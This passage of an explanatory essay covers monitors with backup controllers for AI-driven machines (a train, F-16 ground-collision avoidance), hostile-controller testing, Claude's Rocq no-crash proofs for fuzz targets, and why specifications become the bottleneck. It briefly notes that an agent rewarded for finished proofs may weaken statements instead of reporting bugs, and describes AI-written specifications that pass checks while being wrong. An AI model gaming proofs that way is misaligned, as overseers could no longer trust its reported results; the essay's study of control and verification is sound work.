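y = ReLU(2p − q) − 0.6 × ReLU(p + q − 1)

Interval bounds now give y ≥ −0.6, and the network passes. Its answers differ from the old network's, so the developers have to check whether it still does its job. Agarwal's result rules out an inspector who can quickly and correctly judge every AI, but builders don't need such an inspector if they are willing to build only what their own inspector can approve.

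### When a backup must take over

Engineers can avoid verifying a learned network if something else stops its mistakes from doing damage. Jeannin and colleagues suggested this for ACAS X, and Dalrymple for power grids. A monitor checks each action the network proposes. If the monitor rejects an action, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers prove properties of only the monitor, the switch and the backup.

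The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. Let R be the set of states from which the backup is certain to keep the machine safe. The monitor's rule is:

allow an action only if the machine stays safe until the next check and is then still in R

For the train in the earlier examples, the backup is full braking, and R contains the states with v² ≤ 2bx. Suppose that a neural network now drives the train at 40 m/s and proposes a new acceleration every second. Before accepting a proposal, the monitor needs this much track:

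| Proposed acceleration | Covered in one second | Braking distance afterwards | Track needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s² | 40.2 m | 1,020.1 m | 1,060.3 m |
| 0 | 40 m | 1,000 m | 1,040 m |
| −0.4 m/s² | 39.8 m | 980.1 m | 1,019.9 m |

With 1,050 m left, the monitor rejects the acceleration but lets the train coast. Platzer and Quesel's controller would brake fully at that point, because it allows for the worst thing the driver might do. A monitor that checks the actual proposed action can interfere less.

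As with the earlier controller, checking only whether the train can stop from its present position would be too late, because the train covers about 40 m before the next check. If the monitor takes half a second to answer, the train needs another 20 m.

The earlier proof applies here, with R as the invariant. The network doesn't appear in that proof, so the proof holds for a network of any size, even one optimized to crash the train.

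### A backup for fighter pilots

The US Air Force has used this design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the network. An onboard computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the computer rolled it upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the computer takes over, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the diving aircraft up.

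The right moment to take over depends on speed, as it does for the train. Suppose a jet dives at 200 m/s at an angle of 30°. It needs one second to roll upright and then curves upwards with an acceleration of 40 m/s², which gives the curve a radius of 200²/40 = 1,000 m. The jet loses 100 m during the roll and another 134 m in the curve, so the backup must take over at least 234 m above the ground. At 300 m/s, the minimum is 451 m. Taking over much earlier would also be a mistake, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would want to turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

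The Air Force's evidence came mainly from simulations and flight tests, which tested the design rather than a proof. Still, the evidence shows that a backup can protect an aircraft from a pilot whose next action nobody can predict.

### Finding the region, and harms without one

For a train, R is one inequality. For more complicated machines, engineers may have to train a network to recognise R and then verify that network. A benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for control problems with two to six variables, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. As in any invariant proof, the tools have to prove that every state in the learned region is safe and that the controller never takes the system out of it. In a related benchmark, the tools check whether a small drone's controller is stable, but another neural network approximates how the drone flies, so the result also depends on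 that approximation.

This strategy covers control commands best, but it also covers some actions of an office assistant. For example, a monitor can block any payment that would take the day's total above €1,000, and doing nothing is an adequate backup. The rule still allows a €900 payment to a fraudster.

Advice is harder for a different reason. A chatbot can decline to answer as its backup, but the monitor has to recognise which answers would do harm. It can check a payment by comparing two numbers, but to check advice about a divorce it would have to predict what the client will do and how things will turn out. The same problem arises with persuasion, and with research whose results might be dangerous if other people used them.

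Engineers could find out whether a monitor is enough to keep a particular machine safe by putting a hostile controller inside it. The HACMS attackers had full control of a drone's camera software and tried to break out. Attackers could similarly train a network to overload a power grid or crash a train, and the monitor would have to stop it for months. The engineers would record every safety violation, and how much useful work the monitor blocked when an ordinary network was in control. If violations occurred only when an assumption about the hardware was false, and the monitor blocked little useful work, nobody would need to verify the network to prevent those violations.

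### Proofs for 123 libraries

People can often check a product without knowing anything about who or what made it. This matters more as AI writes more software. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. ARIA's programme has also turned towards tools for such proofs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs rely on. Even an eight-byte input has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer testing a million per second would need over 500,000 years to try them all.

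Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into properties. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they covered 239 test programs from 123 libraries and proved for each:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also patched the bugs it found. The work took a few weeks, whereas seL4's proof took about 20 person-years. The two are not fully comparable, because seL4's proof covers everything the seL4 kernel's code does, while Claude's proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers, such as opening every photograph as a black rectangle.

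The proofs are also limited by their model of the environment, which assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, certain Linux behaviour, and programs that do one thing at a time. Most servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so a compiler error can't undermine the result.

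*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about a billion lines of Rocq for the project. No person could read that much, and nobody has to if the kernel is sound. But the more people rely on proofs that only a computer has checked, the more harm a flaw like those in Lean's kernel could do.

### Why cheap proofs make specifications the bottleneck

Suppose a proof used to take 1,000 hours of expert work, and its specification took another 50 hours to write and review, or about 5% of the total. If AI cuts the work on the proof to one hour, the specification takes up about 98%. The cryptography company Succinct ran into this problem in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The main human bottleneck was checking Claude's definitions by hand against a research paper, because the definitions worked but were hard to read.

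Proofs used to be hard to produce, which gave reviewers some help. Keles points out that researchers who spent years on a proof had their reputations at stake, and that other experts then studied and built on the result. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and experts can't study all of it that closely.

AI can also produce a specification that looks right but isn't. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met, and Lean allows any conclusion to be proved from it, including the false one.

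In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could read 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When language models wrote specifications for programs, other models judging them missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. An agent rewarded for every finished proof also has a reason to weaken a statement instead of reporting a bug.

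The description of the program can be wrong as well. When researchers asked Claude to model the code of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned something close to the appendix of the paper that Etcd's method is based on. This description passed every check but had little to do with the actual code.

For software, engineers can reduce this risk by running the original and the model on the same inputs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy 4,071 functions of the main Python interpreter into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they tried to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the result. The work also led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory. So AI can speed up modelling too, at least for things that a computer can run repeatedly, which patients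 and elections are not.

### Products that nobody can specify

Product checks work well for code, though better for some kinds than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state exactly what the engine has to do, while a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. They can still prove useful things about the seat, such as that it never comes loose. Similarly, they can prove that an app never shows one customer's messages to another, but not that people will like using it.

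Research divides along similar lines. A checker can confirm an AI's proof of a theorem, as Lean did for Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can't confirm that a new drug works, because that depends on facts that only a trial can supply. A checker can sometimes verify part of a piece of advice. For example, an AI that recommends a dose could attach a proof that the dose is below the limit for a 70 kg patient, though the proof wouldn't show that the patient weighs 70 kg or needs the drug. Persuasion may contain almost nothing to check, since a text can mislead people without containing a false statement.

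Two experiments would show how much this strategy can achieve. In the first, researchers would plant errors in the specifications of large programs and ask reviewers with AI tools to find them. If the reviewers find nearly all the errors in a few hours, easily produced proofs will make software much safer. If they miss a third, many certificates will provide little assurance, even if the checker is sound.

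In the second test, two teams would separately write a specification for good advice, say on pensions, and apply both to the same 1,000 recommendations. If the results differed on ten, the teams could probably settle those differences and leave the rest to a checker. If they differed on 300, a client would learn little from a proof that an AI had met either specification.
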